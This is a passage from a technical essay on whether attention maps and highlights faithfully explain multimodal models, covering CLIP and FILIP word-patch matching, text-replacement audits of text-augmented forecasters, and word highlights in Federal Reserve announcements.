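With attention averaged over heads and layers, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.63, depending on the model, language and task. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, 24 to 40 percent, so Papi and colleagues overstate the match when they describe attention as capturing 49 to 63 percent of the input's relevance. The correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.75 when they blanked out the encoder's output vectors instead of the sound, so mixing inside the encoder accounts for only part of the gap from a perfect correlation.

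They also deleted the moments that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the transcript deteriorated. Attention scored 41.2, where higher is better. Blanking out sound scored 52.9 at the same time resolution and 91.3 when it also distinguished between sound frequencies. Attention took minutes to produce, while the blanking experiments took from about a day to more than a week. Attention may well be good enough for timing words, but it is a rough guide to which moments the transcript depends on.

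### Matching words to parts of a picture

CLIP reduces a picture to one vector and a caption to another, so its training provides no direct information about which word belongs to which part of the picture. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *FILIP*, built a model that compares every token with every patch, a small square of the picture. For a picture with $n$ patches, the score is

$$s=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_r\,(p_k\cdot w_r)$$

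where $p_k$ is the vector of patch $k$ and $w_r$ that of token $r$. Each patch contributes its similarity to the token it matches best.

Suppose the caption is "red balloon" and the picture has two patches, one of the balloon and one of the sky. The balloon patch has a similarity of 0.5 with "red" and 0.8 with "balloon", and the sky patch has 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging the highest similarity for each patch gives a score of (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. FILIP also computes a second score by averaging the highest similarity for each token, which gives (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65.

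These similarities are part of the forward path, unlike those in GS-Fuse's token-to-step loss, but a high similarity may still have no effect on the score. Changing the balloon patch's similarity with "red" from 0.5 to 0 or 0.7 would leave the first score at 0.55, because the patch matches "balloon" better.

In a controlled comparison, replacing CLIP's score with FILIP's raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, from 30.4 to 34.3 percent. The evidence that FILIP finds the right matches is weaker, because it consists mainly of example pictures. In these, FILIP's patches showing a lifeboat or a butterfly match the words for it, while CLIP's do not. FILIP's developers excluded the tokens that pad short captions to a standard length, because including them reduced performance. They suspect patches would otherwise match the padding instead of real words.

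### CLIP maps that favour the background

Many researchers make maps from CLIP by computing the cosine similarity between the caption's vector and each image patch's vector. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, compared such maps with the known outlines of the objects named in the text. On all four datasets, all five versions of CLIP gave the background a higher average score than the object, by 10 to 28 percentage points. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had reported the same reversal in both main types of image network. Li and colleagues also found that the map for a correct label looked much like the map for an empty text, which means that many patches scored high regardless of the words.

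The remedy computes the map along a new path through the trained network, which uses a different attention formula and skips some of the layers. On one dataset, this made the map far better at locating objects, raising the difference between object and background from −16.7 to +31.2 points. The classifications still came from the unchanged original path, so their accuracy stayed at 47.09 percent.

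The reversed maps also do not prove that CLIP relies on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests for this by grouping patches into meaningful regions, weakening the attention to one region inside the image encoder, and measuring how much the similarity with the caption falls. If the similarity fell sharply when attention to the water around a boat was weakened, that would show that the score depends on the water, even though the word "boat" does not refer to it.

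Simple similarity maps are still in use. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) adapts one to SigLIP-2, a newer model that uses attention to combine its patches into a single image vector. A patch's cosine similarity does not include the weight the patch receives in this step.

### Explaining a similarity score by pairs

A map with one score per patch cannot show which word the patch was important for. Möller and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, instead attribute the similarity to pairs, each consisting of a word and a patch. If the caption's vector were simply the sum of its words' contributions $a_i$, and the picture's vector the sum of its patches' contributions $b_j$, the unscaled similarity would split exactly:

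$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j b_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}a_i\cdot b_j$$

Real encoders are more complex than this, so the method, Integrated Jacobians, extends Integrated Gradients to estimate a similar breakdown. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the pair scores to predict which parts of a scene people look at. Agreement with human gaze is evidence that the pair scores are plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful.

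*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) estimates the pair scores by hiding random sets of words and patches, recomputing the similarity, and fitting a formula with a constant, a term for each word or patch, and a term for each pair. Suppose there is one word and one patch, and the similarity is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.12 with only the word visible, 0.14 with only the patch visible, and 0.30 with both visible. The word adds 0.02 by itself, the patch adds 0.04, and the pair adds another 0.14.

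A picture of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens form 5,880 word–patch pairs. The method saves time by encoding the masked pictures and masked captions separately, so encoding 100 of each gives 10,000 similarities. In tests on two large image datasets, methods that score pairs did better than methods that score single words and patches. Baniecki and colleagues used deletion tests and also checked whether the highlighted patches lie on the right object, so their result is relevant to both dependence and correspondence.

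However, this masking measures what the similarity score depends on, and a forecaster might not use that score. A tester could mask words and price steps in the same way and record the forecast instead. This would be slower in a model with cross-attention, because the fusion layers would have to rerun for every combination of masked text and masked prices.

### From picture patches to price steps

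Some of these findings should also apply to word–price matching. CLIP's maps show that training on whole pairs does not guarantee correct matches between their parts. The empty-text comparison is also easy to apply here. If "raises" and an empty announcement match the same price steps best, we learn little about the word from the match.

Apparently nobody has marked which phrase of an announcement corresponds to which five-minute price bar, so there are no correct answers to check the alignment scores against. In translation, bilingual readers can mark which German word corresponds to "gentlemen", and in images, anyone can outline a balloon. It isn't clear that anyone could do the same for price bars, because each bar reflects the whole release, what investors had expected, and any other news that arrived at the time. Even if two experts agreed on a match, their agreement might only reflect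 a shared theory of the market.

Artificial data avoid this problem, and Dual-Forecaster's showcase is the nearest thing to a known match in forecasting. Wu and colleagues generated each series by combining a randomly chosen trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. They used rules to write a description of each series, then had a language model paraphrase it. Because the correct description of every series is known, we can tell that the matches in their similarity grid are right.

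The grid is a single illustration without an accuracy figure, and it compares whole descriptions with whole series, so it can't show whether the word "upward" matches the steps where the series rises. The contrastive loss behind the matching also covers only descriptions of past prices, but descriptions of the future series help the forecast more. When Wu and colleagues gave the model both kinds of text, the mean squared error was 0.515. Removing the descriptions of the past raised it to 0.536, and removing those of the future raised it to 0.631. Descriptions of the future help because they contain part of the answer, but the model learned to use them without any loss that matched them to a series.

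Wu and colleagues' other data would allow a stricter test. For six public datasets, they divided each series into roughly straight segments, measured each segment's slope and noise, and generated a text describing the segments, so each phrase belongs to a known stretch of the series. A tester could count how often the tokens of "decreasing" are most similar to steps in the segment they describe, and compare that with the count for randomly chosen segments. Passing would show that a model can match a description with a shape. It would not establish that the model matches "inflation remains elevated" with the right price bar, because central bank statements do not describe the shape of a price series.

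## Tests on forecasting models: replacing the text and masking attention

A highlight can't show which words a forecast depends on if the forecast doesn't depend on the text. The text-replacement test checks whether it does before anyone examines individual words. The tester replaces the text, keeps the model's numerical inputs the same, and measures how much the forecast or its error changes.

The field's standard test, which compares the full model with a version whose text branch is switched off, is weaker. Developers credit the text if the full model is more accurate, but a branch that added the same correction to every forecast, regardless of the text, could produce the same gain.

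### Three forecasters that barely respond to their text

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics or Structure?*, ran text-replacement tests on three models whose developers had reported gains from text on the same public benchmark, Time-MMD. It covers nine domains, including Economy, Energy and Health, and pairs each entry in a numerical series with text from public reports. The models use text in different ways:

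- TaTS turns each text into a vector with GPT-2, an early language model, and feeds the vector to the forecaster as extra channels next to the numerical history.
- MM-TSFlib encodes the text with BERT and adds the result to the forecast at the end.
- Aurora condenses BERT's word vectors into ten learned tokens, which the numerical part reads through cross-attention. It is a pretrained model that its users run without further training.

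The researchers tried five substitutes for the real texts: an empty string, the sentence "Time series data point.", a text from another date in the same domain, a text from an unrelated domain, and a list of the future values that the model was supposed to predict. The table shows how the mean squared error changed.

| Text given to the model | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
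| Constant sentence | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| Text from another date | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| Text from another domain | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| The future values themselves | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text branch switched off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.54% |

No substitute text changed the error by more than 0.16 percent. Even a text that contained the answers didn't help, but the models may have been unable to read them, because GPT-2 and BERT split numbers into pieces and preserve little information about their size. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "a sharp rise is expected" would test the models more directly.

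The test differed between Aurora and the other two models. Aurora was already trained, so changing its text shows whether the trained model responds to the text. For TaTS and MM-TSFlib, the researchers retrained the forecaster on each kind of substitute text, which shows whether the right text helps a model learn to forecast. The two tests can give different results because a trained model might depend heavily on its text even though a retrained one would do equally well without it.

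### The numerical column that came with the text

If the content of the text doesn't matter, something else must explain why switching off the text branch made MM-TSFlib and TaTS worse. Sridhar and colleagues found it in the data files. Time-MMD includes a column of numerical forecasts, which a language model produced from each series' own past and which resemble a smoothed running average. Call this column $p$, and let $f$ be the output of the main forecaster. TaTS then computes

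$$\hat y = 0.5\,f + 0.5\,p$$

where $f$ has access to the text, and MM-TSFlib computes

$$\hat y = 0.9\,f + 0.1\,\big(\text{LN}(t)+p\big)$$

where $t$ is the text's contribution and LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In both models, the switch that turns off the text also turns off $p$.

Suppose $f$ is 104, $p$ is 100 and the outcome is 101. TaTS forecasts 102, with a squared error of 1. When the text branch is off, it forecasts 104, with a squared error of 9. The whole improvement comes from averaging two numerical forecasts, although the comparison makes the text look very useful.

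To separate the effect of the text from that of $p$, Sridhar and colleagues set $p$ to zero and left the text unchanged. MM-TSFlib's error rose by 1.52 percent, close to the 1.87 percent rise with both switched off, and the confidence intervals overlap. The text may account for the remaining 0.35 points, but the evidence doesn't show that it does. For TaTS, the same test raised the error by 20 percent, which is hard to interpret because replacing half of the forecast with zero also halves its scale. The source of the gain in TaTS therefore has to be inferred indirectly. Switching off the branch removes both the text and $p$, and changing the text has no effect, so the branch's gain probably came from $p$.

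MM-TSFlib's equation lets the text affect the forecast only slightly. As written, layer normalization fixes the size of the text's contribution across the forecast steps, and the model then multiplies it by 0.1. Apart from any learned rescaling, the text can slightly change the shape of the predicted path but can't raise or lower its average level, even when an announcement should move the whole path.

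TaTS's blend with $p$ appears in its released code but not in its paper. The code also blocked the training signal to the layer that converts text vectors into extra channels, so that layer kept its random starting values. Sridhar and colleagues fixed this before running their tests, but TaTS still didn't respond to the text. Tracing a model from its published equations alone, as with GS-Fuse, can miss details like these.

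A change of 0.00 percent after retraining is odd, because changing an input that matters even slightly usually leads training to a slightly different result. In some versions of TaTS, the text may have had no way to affect the forecast. DLinear, one of the eight forecasters tested inside TaTS, predicts each channel from that channel's own past, so text in separate channels can't affect the series of interest.

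### What the average hides

The average error across the nine domains is a poor measure of economic forecasting accuracy. Aurora's MSE was 72.7 in the Security domain and 0.033 in Economy, and Security accounts for 94 percent of the total. Doubling the Economy error would have raised the average by only 0.04 percent.

The separate Economy results are more mixed. TaTS's error moved by at most 0.03 percent, whichever forecaster and substitute text were used, so the finding for TaTS holds there too. Aurora's error changed by −3.5 to +4.7 percent. With texts from other dates, five of the eight versions of MM-TSFlib did slightly better and three did worse, by up to 8.1 percent. Sridhar and colleagues attribute such isolated changes to noise on a very small error. The mix of increases and decreases supports this explanation, but text may still have a modest effect on the Economy forecasts.

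An unchanged error also doesn't prove that the forecasts stayed the same. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 98 and 102 have the same squared error. Sridhar and colleagues compared Aurora's forecasts with and without the text and found an average squared difference of 0.041. Aurora draws its forecasts at random from a distribution, and the difference was still 0.035 in a run with the text branch switched off, so most of the 0.041 is probably random variation.

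One Aurora result needs checking. Switching off the text branch gave exactly the same error as using the original text in all nine domains, while an empty text changed the Economy error by 3.5 percent. Aurora's runs repeat exactly when the random seed is fixed, so identical errors suggest identical calculations, which would be surprising if only one of the runs used the text. Perhaps the switch did nothing, or the original text never reached the forecast. Someone could check this with the code the researchers have released.

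### Aurora's even attention

Sridhar and colleagues also measured how evenly Aurora spreads its attention over the ten condensed tokens, using normalized entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k\log\alpha_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$. The value is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when one token has all the weight. It was about 0.975 for every text, including the empty one.

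A highlight based on such weights could still look focused. If one token had a weight of 0.215 and the other nine had 0.087 each, the entropy would also be 0.975. Software that makes the highest weight fully dark would shade that token at 100 percent and the others at 41 percent. These tokens also mix information from the whole text, so readers could not attribute the shading to particular words.

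Aurora's evenly spread attention doesn't prove that it ignores its text. An equally weighted average of ten vectors still changes when the vectors change, and entropy stays the same if the largest weight moves from one token to another. The near-identical errors after the text was changed are much better evidence that Aurora ignores it.

The audit covers one benchmark and three models, all of which use frozen text encoders, whose parameters stay fixed while the forecaster trains. An encoder trained together with the forecaster might detect distinctions that these encoders miss.

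### Forecasters that do use their text

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Fidel-TS*, got the opposite result from a similar test. Fidel-TS is a benchmark whose texts are mostly weather forecasts for the period the model has to predict. The researchers tested FIATS, a transformer some of them had developed earlier, on three of the benchmark's datasets, giving it the right weather text, weather text from a different time, or no text. The table shows the MSE of its day-ahead forecasts in each case, along with that of the best model that uses only numbers.

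| Series | Right text | Text from another time | No text | Best numbers-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power in Calgary | 0.109 | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Wind and solar power in Germany | 0.044 | 0.112 | 0.128 | 0.084 |
| Weather measurements in Jena | 0.333 | 0.431 | 0.478 | 0.356 |

Replacing the right text with text from another time raised FIATS's error by 29 to 155 percent. The replacement text is a good control because it has the same style and vocabulary as the right text, so FIATS must have been using the content of the written forecasts.

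These increases overstate the value of the text. Without it, FIATS did worse than the best numbers-only model in all three cases, presumably because it was designed to use text. For German wind and solar power, the fairer comparison is between the best numbers-only model (0.084) and FIATS with text (0.044), which is still a reduction of almost half. On data from California's electricity grid, FIATS did worse than the best numbers-only model at every forecast length, even with weather text.

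Xu and colleagues left out economics because nobody knows in advance when a news story will appear, and a text collected afterwards may reveal the outcome. This reasoning is weaker for central bank decisions and inflation releases, which come out on a published timetable.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, compared forecasts with and without text on 14 datasets, eight of them from Time-MMD. Numbers-only models had the lowest MSE on six datasets. They found that text is most likely to help when the numerical model is weak, there is plenty of training data, the fusion method suits the data, and the text contains information missing from the series. They also list a powerful text model as a condition, but the evidence for this comes mainly from language models given the numbers and text in a prompt. In models with a separate text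 encoder, a larger encoder hardly helped.

In the Economy results, the best model was PatchTST without text, with an error of 0.014. Adding text raised its error to 0.019, and raised that of Chronos, a pretrained numerical model, from 0.061 to 0.153. Text reduced DLinear's error from 0.161 to 0.137, but DLinear was far less accurate to begin with.

Comparisons with and without text can't show whether a model uses the content, as the Time-MMD column demonstrates, but an experiment on artificial data in the same study can. The researchers generated series whose trend changes direction and paired them with text such as "decreasing trend". In one version, the change happened just as the forecast began, so only the text indicated the new direction. Adding the text reduced the MSE from 0.811 to 0.477. In the other version, the change was already visible in the past data, and the text reduced the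 error only from 0.449 to 0.428. A branch that ignored the content couldn't have predicted the new direction in the first version, so the large gain there is good evidence that the model used the text.

The two versions resemble a surprise rate cut and an expected one. The announcement of a surprise cut provides new information to both investors and the model. If investors have expected a cut for weeks, recent prices may already reflect most of the information in the announcement, and a good model may barely use it.

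Large language models that take the numbers and a news article in one prompt change their forecasts when the article changes, but the new forecasts aren't necessarily better. Xu and colleagues gave several language models weather text with a traffic series. For week-ahead forecasts, the text reduced the error of DeepSeek-R1 from 2.154 to 1.138, but raised that of the smaller Qwen3-14B from 2.546 to 2.911. Both models date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's best, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models use text.

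### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is what the texts contain. A forecast of heavy cloud adds information about tomorrow's solar power that past output doesn't contain. Time-MMD's texts come from web searches for reports and news about each date, and much of their information may already be in the numbers. Xu and colleagues warn that some of these searches may have returned documents from after the forecast date. Such documents should have made the text more useful, so they can't explain why three models didn't use it.

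The encoders may also remove most of the variety in the texts. Sridhar and colleagues reported that the GPT-2 vectors of consecutive texts in Time-MMD had an average cosine similarity of 0.992. The similarity was still 0.956 when they shuffled the dates so that neighbouring texts came from unrelated times. A small forecaster would have to learn from tiny differences between the vectors. It would also have few examples, because many of Time-MMD's series are monthly and contain only a few hundred values, whereas the Calgary solar dataset has more than 560,000.

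Economic announcements share features with both benchmarks. Like weather forecasts, they can contain information that isn't in past prices. But there are few of them, and a central bank reuses much of its wording from one statement to the next, so their vectors may be as hard to tell apart as those in Time-MMD. Neither result therefore shows how a given announcement model behaves. GS-Fuse's small gain from text doesn't show this either, because the comparison branch also had access to the text.

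### Does attention mark the predicted peak?

A text-replacement test can show that a forecast uses its text, but not whether attention identifies the parts that matter. Several papers from 2026 test attention or learned masks in forecasting models. Of the four models discussed here, only the influenza model DSA reads text, and its tested attention weights apply to whole weeks of text. None of the four tests covers single words in an announcement, but they show what can go wrong when someone reads a forecasting model's attention as an explanation.

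In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) studied a model that forecasts Panama's hourly electricity demand for the next day. The model turns the past week of demand into an image and summarizes the image as one vector, which is the query in cross-attention over 24 tokens. Each token holds weather and calendar data for one hour of the coming day. Each hour therefore gets an attention weight, and a reader might assume that the hour with the highest weight explains when the model expects demand to peak.

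The researchers compared the forecast peak and the hour with the most attention against the true peak on 31 days. The forecast peak had a median error of 0 hours and fell in the right hour on 52 percent of days. The hour with the most attention was typically 5 hours from the true peak and never matched it. The forecast was closer on 27 days, attention was closer on two, and they tied on the other two.

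A single highest weight can be misleading when the profile is flat, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka also added up the attention within one hour of each peak. With equal weights, each three-hour window would receive 12.5 percent of the attention. The actual share was 1.16 times that, or about 14.5 percent, around the true peak; 1.14 times around the hour when demand had peaked a week earlier; and 1.11 times around the model's predicted peak. Attention was therefore barely concentrated around the hour that the model predicted.

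The profile still had much the same shape every day, with an average correlation of 0.83 between each day's profile and the overall average, so it wasn't noise. It also responded to the input, becoming almost flat when the researchers replaced the weather data with average values. Checking only whether the attention was stable and sensitive to the input would not have shown that the obvious interpretation was wrong.

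The error of the attention peak varied widely with the random starting values. On the 30 days available for all three training runs, its median was 4.5, 6.0 and 1.0 hours, while the forecast's median error was 0 hours in each run. A developer who trained only the third version might have concluded that attention finds the peak fairly well.

These results rule out one interpretation of the profile, but they don't show that the forecast doesn't depend on the hours with high attention. Morning weather could affect afternoon demand, so an important hour needn't be the peak hour. The model could also have learned the timing from past demand. Predicting the same peak hour as last week was right as often as the forecast. To find out which hours mattered, the researchers would have needed to change the data for individual hours and measure the effect on the forecast. Their weather replacement changed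 all 24 hours at once, and they used it to study the attention profile.

An alignment map that links the word "raises" to a particular five-minute price bar could mislead readers in the same way, even if the link is stable.

### Hiding the weeks with the most attention

Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026), in *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, measured the effect on forecast errors directly. Their model, DSA, forecasts flu-like illness in the United States for the next 12 weeks from the past 36 weeks of health statistics and accompanying texts from Time-MMD. It reduces each week's text to one vector. Cross-attention then uses the statistics to weight the weeks of text, and the text to weight the weeks of statistics.

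For each direction, the researchers hid the three weeks with the most attention, three random weeks, or the three with the least. The table shows how much the MSE rose.

| Direction, as named in the paper | Most attention | Random | Least attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text→Numerical | 1.444 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Numerical→Text | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

This is the order one would expect if attention is informative, and it was the same when they hid between one and 12 weeks. The effect in the first row is very large for a model whose normal error is a little over 1.

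The paper uses its direction names inconsistently, so it is hard to tell what the researchers hid in that row. In the equations, "text to numerical" attention takes its queries from text and its keys and values from numbers, so hiding the attended weeks would mean hiding numbers. But the description of a related experiment defines the term the other way around, with queries from numbers and keys and values from text. The appendix also explains the large effect by saying that the removed weeks of text contained concentrated information with no numerical substitute. By the researchers' account, the effect of 1.444 therefore comes from hiding text.

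The size of the effect leaves some doubt about this. In a single training run, a version of DSA without any text had an error of 1.085, against 1.032 for the full model. Using text therefore lowered the error by 0.053, yet hiding three weeks of it supposedly raised the error by 27 times that amount. Such a large increase would be more natural if the test had hidden the latest illness figures from the flu model. Hiding text could still have a large effect if the trained model had come to rely on it and handled the gap badly, much as FIATS did worse without its text than models that had never used any. The researchers plan to publish their code, which should resolve the question.

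Either way, the result may depend more on the weeks' dates than on their content. In the direction with the large effect, the weeks with the most attention were overwhelmingly the most recent ones. Recent data matter in most forecasts, so a rule that always picked the last three weeks might have done as well as attention. The random weeks don't control for this, because most of them are older. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and therefore don't claim that attention causes the effect. A fairer test would compare hiding high-attention weeks with hiding low-attention weeks of similar age.

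DSA trains part of its text encoder, unlike the three models that did not use their text on the same benchmark. Freezing the encoder raised its average error over ten runs from 1.120 to 1.217. This suggests that adapting the encoder helps, but it doesn't show that DSA uses the content of the texts. The gain of 0.053 from adding text comes from one run and is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.096 between runs of the full model. A simple and much clearer test would be to give the trained model texts from another year while keeping the illness figures the same.

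Even if attention identifies the right weeks of text, it can't identify the right headline within a week. DSA averages all the token vectors for a week before cross-attention, so the weights tested here don't score each word separately.

### Attention that is easier to interpret

In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) present a forecaster for irregular measurements, such as hospital data with heart rate recorded every few minutes and liver function tested once a day. The model takes no text as input. To predict one variable, it weighs the latest values of all variables in one attention calculation and their latest rates of change in another, then adds both results to the predicted variable's last known value. They report that attention-erasure tests, which are the same kind of test as zeroing weights in text classifiers, verify that the model's explanations are faithful.

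Such tests are more likely to succeed with this design than with text because CVTA converts each variable to a vector separately. When attention is applied, the vector for blood pressure contains no information about potassium, so erasing the weight on potassium removes its entire contribution to that step. In text classifiers, attention was also a better guide when the encoder processed each word without context.

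According to CVTA's equations, an attention weight depends on which variable is being predicted, which variables have been measured, and how long ago, but not on the measured values. A normal potassium result and an alarming one would get the same weight if they were equally old. High attention on potassium therefore can't be a response to an unusual result, though a doctor might read it that way. The value can still change the forecast, because it enters through the vector that the weight multiplies.

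### Masks that the forecast has to pass through

Another approach is to make the explanation part of the forward path, so that the forecast can't use what the explanation leaves out. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, do this in IB-Forecast, a model that reads only numbers. It works in four steps:

1. It rescales each series by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then subtracts a learned seasonal pattern $Q$, such as the usual daily cycle. The remainder $D$ is whatever is unusual about this stretch of data.
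2. It cuts $D$ into patches, and a small network assigns each patch a probability of being useful.
3. It keeps the patches with a probability above one half and sets the others to zero.
4. It forecasts from the remaining patches alone, then restores the seasonal pattern, scale and mean.

If $m$ is the mask of ones and zeros and $f$ is the forecasting network, the result is

$$\hat Y=\sigma\,\big(f(m\odot D)+Q\big)+\mu$$

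where $Q$ now covers the hours or days to be predicted. During training, a penalty keeps the share of open patches near a limit that the user sets. The researchers report that IB-Forecast matches the accuracy of leading opaque models while using only 14 to 20 percent of the observations.

The mask is more plausible as a faithful explanation than GS-Fuse's salience score, which isn't used to compute the forecast. Setting a patch to zero also keeps the input fairly realistic, because a zero here means that this stretch followed the usual seasonal pattern.

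Zheng and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the mean, scale and seasonal pattern stay fixed. The mean and scale come from the whole series, including the closed patches. Suppose a closed patch covers a quarter of the history and someone raises all its values by 4. The mean rises by 1, and the model adds this mean to every step of the forecast, so the closed patch still affects the forecast, although not through $f$.

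A closed patch can also affect which other patches stay open, because the network that sets the mask takes all the patches as input. An unusual fall in one patch might lead the network to close it and open its neighbour. The fall would then affect the forecast by changing which patches $f$ receives. The mask correctly lists those patches, but it doesn't show why the network selected them.

Adapting this design to announcements would require masking words before the encoder reads them, so that no trace of a masked word remains in its neighbours' vectors. Announcements also have no obvious equivalent of the seasonal pattern to serve as a neutral replacement for masked words. One candidate is the wording of the previous statement, since investors often look for what has changed. Masking a phrase would then mean assuming that the central bank had repeated its earlier wording, which would at least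 give a text it might have published.

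## Highlighted words in economic announcements: case reports and readers

Zhang and colleagues support GS-Fuse's word highlights with two examples, a Federal Reserve interest-rate decision and a report on producer prices. They drew both texts at random, which guards against cherry-picking, and asked whether the highlighted words were economically meaningful or boilerplate. The word scores do not enter the forecast in their published equations, so the examples can't show what the forecast depends on. It is still worth asking whether the word matching selects sensible words and whether those words moved the market.

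### Two highlighted texts

The Federal Reserve text has 63 words and describes a decision from autumn 2014. The central bank kept the target range for its policy rate at 0–0.25 percent, decided to end its asset purchases in October, and continued to reinvest the proceeds of bonds it already held. The text also describes moderate growth, an improving labour market and inflation below the 2 percent goal. Zhang and colleagues list the highlighted phrases as "federal funds rate target range", "0–0.25%", "labor market conditions" and the words about inflation and its longer-run goal. The list does not include the end of the asset purchases. They conclude that the alignment module is sensitive to current policy and to the economic conditions behind the event's market impact.

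The other text describes how the producer price index (PPI), a measure of the prices producers receive, changed in several sectors in June 2021. The researchers report that the highlights cover the name of the index, most of the sector names, the word "increased" and the percentages. They infer that the module is sensitive to how inflation differs between sectors and to the relative size of each increase.

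Marking every occurrence of those words highlights 33 of the 73 words. Most of the others are words such as "the", "for" and "by". A simple rule that marks every figure, together with the verb and noun phrase before it, would select nearly the same words without any model. The Federal Reserve text contains only two figures, 0–0.25 percent and 2 percent, and both are highlighted. Marking both "1.3%" and "25.7%" also does not show that the model distinguishes a small increase from a large one.

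Chance is another possible explanation, depending on how many tokens the highlight marks. GS-Fuse's 256 anchor tokens cover roughly 40 percent of a typical text. If a highlight marked that share at random, it would mark at least one token of a five-token phrase 92 percent of the time ($1-0.6^5$) but all five only 1 percent of the time, so complete phrases are better evidence. But a scorer may mark neighbouring words together just because they often have similar vectors. The printed Federal Reserve text also has far fewer than 256 tokens. If it was the model's whole input, every token was an anchor, and the highlight must have used a stricter cut-off that Zhang and colleagues do not state.

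The paper does not compare GS-Fuse's highlights with random ones, with a rule that highlights numbers, or with those of an untrained GS-Fuse. The untrained model might already produce orderly shading because its word vectors are pretrained. The paper also reports no deletion test. Removing the rate range from one copy of the text and the asset-purchase clause from another would have shown which the forecast depended on more.

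The model may have been trained on the Federal Reserve example, although Zhang and colleagues call both texts "held-out". They train on the earliest 60 percent of the data and test on the latest 20 percent. Their five price series begin between 2008 and 2013 and run to 2022 or later, so the example, which dates from 2014, should fall in the training period for every asset.

### What investors already expected

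The announcement surprise is the part of an announcement that investors did not expect, and it is the part that should move prices on release. Economists often measure it with federal funds futures, contracts that settle at the average of the Federal Reserve's policy rate over a month. As Handlan explains in *Text Shocks and Monetary Surprises* (2022), the price of a contract already reflects any decision that investors expect. The price changes at the announcement only if the decision, or what the Federal Reserve says about later decisions, differs from what investors expected.

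Kuttner's 2001 study made this a standard way to separate expected from unexpected rate changes. Suppose a month has $D$ days, the new rate applies for the last $r$ of them, and the rate implied by the futures price changes by $\Delta f$. Because the contract averages over the whole month, the surprise is

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{D}{r}\,\Delta f$$

If investors expected an increase of 0.10 percentage points and the central bank announces 0.25, the surprise is 0.15. If 20 of the month's 30 days remain, the implied monthly average rises by only 0.10, and multiplying that by 30/20 gives the full surprise of 0.15.

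The direction of a rate change can therefore be a poor guide to the market's reaction. Doh, Song and Yang (2020), in *Deciphering Federal Reserve Communication via Text Analysis of Alternative FOMC Statements*, cite an estimate that an unexpected quarter-point cut raises stock prices by about 1 percent. An unexpected increase should lower them. Yet Zhang and colleagues note in their introduction that the S&P 500 rose by 2.24 percent after a quarter-point increase in March 2022 and by 1.05 percent after another in February 2023. Someone who saw "raise" highlighted in either announcement could easily have concluded, wrongly, that stocks would fall.

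An announcement can also surprise investors about later decisions. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson asked in 2005 whether the Federal Reserve's words, as well as its actions, move markets. According to Doh and colleagues, most studies since then have used assets of different maturities to isolate the effect of communication. A surprise about today's rate moves the futures contract for the current month, but a surprise about future rates can leave that contract unchanged while moving the yields of bonds that mature years later.

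The rate range in GS-Fuse's first example was hardly news, since it had been 0–0.25 percent since December 2008, through more than 40 scheduled meetings. The end of the asset purchases was more likely to be news, although investors probably expected that too. Doh and colleagues note that drafts for the September 2014 meeting already discussed how long rates would stay low after the purchases ended, and one draft said "some time" instead of "considerable time". The text that Zhang and colleagues printed has no such phrase, so no highlight in it could have marked the guidance on how long rates would stay low.

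The rate range might still help a model predict how far one-month Treasury yields will move, because a policy rate near zero leaves them little room to fall. If GS-Fuse used the range this way, highlighting it would be faithful to the model. But an analyst would be wrong to take the highlighted range as the cause of that day's market reaction.

Suppose instead that the end of the asset purchases did move bond yields and a highlight marked that clause. An economist would approve, but if deleting the clause left the forecast unchanged, the highlight would be unfaithful. Checking whether a highlight is faithful therefore requires testing the model, even when we know what moved the market.

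### Statements the Federal Reserve could have released

Economists can get realistic alternative texts from the Federal Reserve, whose staff draft several versions of the statement before each meeting. The drafts become public about five years later. Some are more "dovish" (favouring lower interest rates) and others more "hawkish" (favouring higher ones). The staff write them all with the same economic information, so the drafts differ mainly in policy and in how they describe it.

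Handlan used these drafts to separate policy news from news about the economy. She adapted XLNet, a pretrained language model, to predict how expectations of the policy rate change between 10 minutes before a statement's release and 20 minutes after it. She then applied the model to the released statement $x$ and to the $K$ drafts $x_k$ for the same meeting:

$$\text{text shock}=F(x)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}F(x_k)$$

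where $F$ is the predicted change. If the prediction is 3 hundredths of a percentage point for the released statement and −2, 1 and 4 for three drafts, the drafts average 1 and the text shock is 2. The subtraction removes the effect of what the drafts have in common, especially their assessment of the economy.

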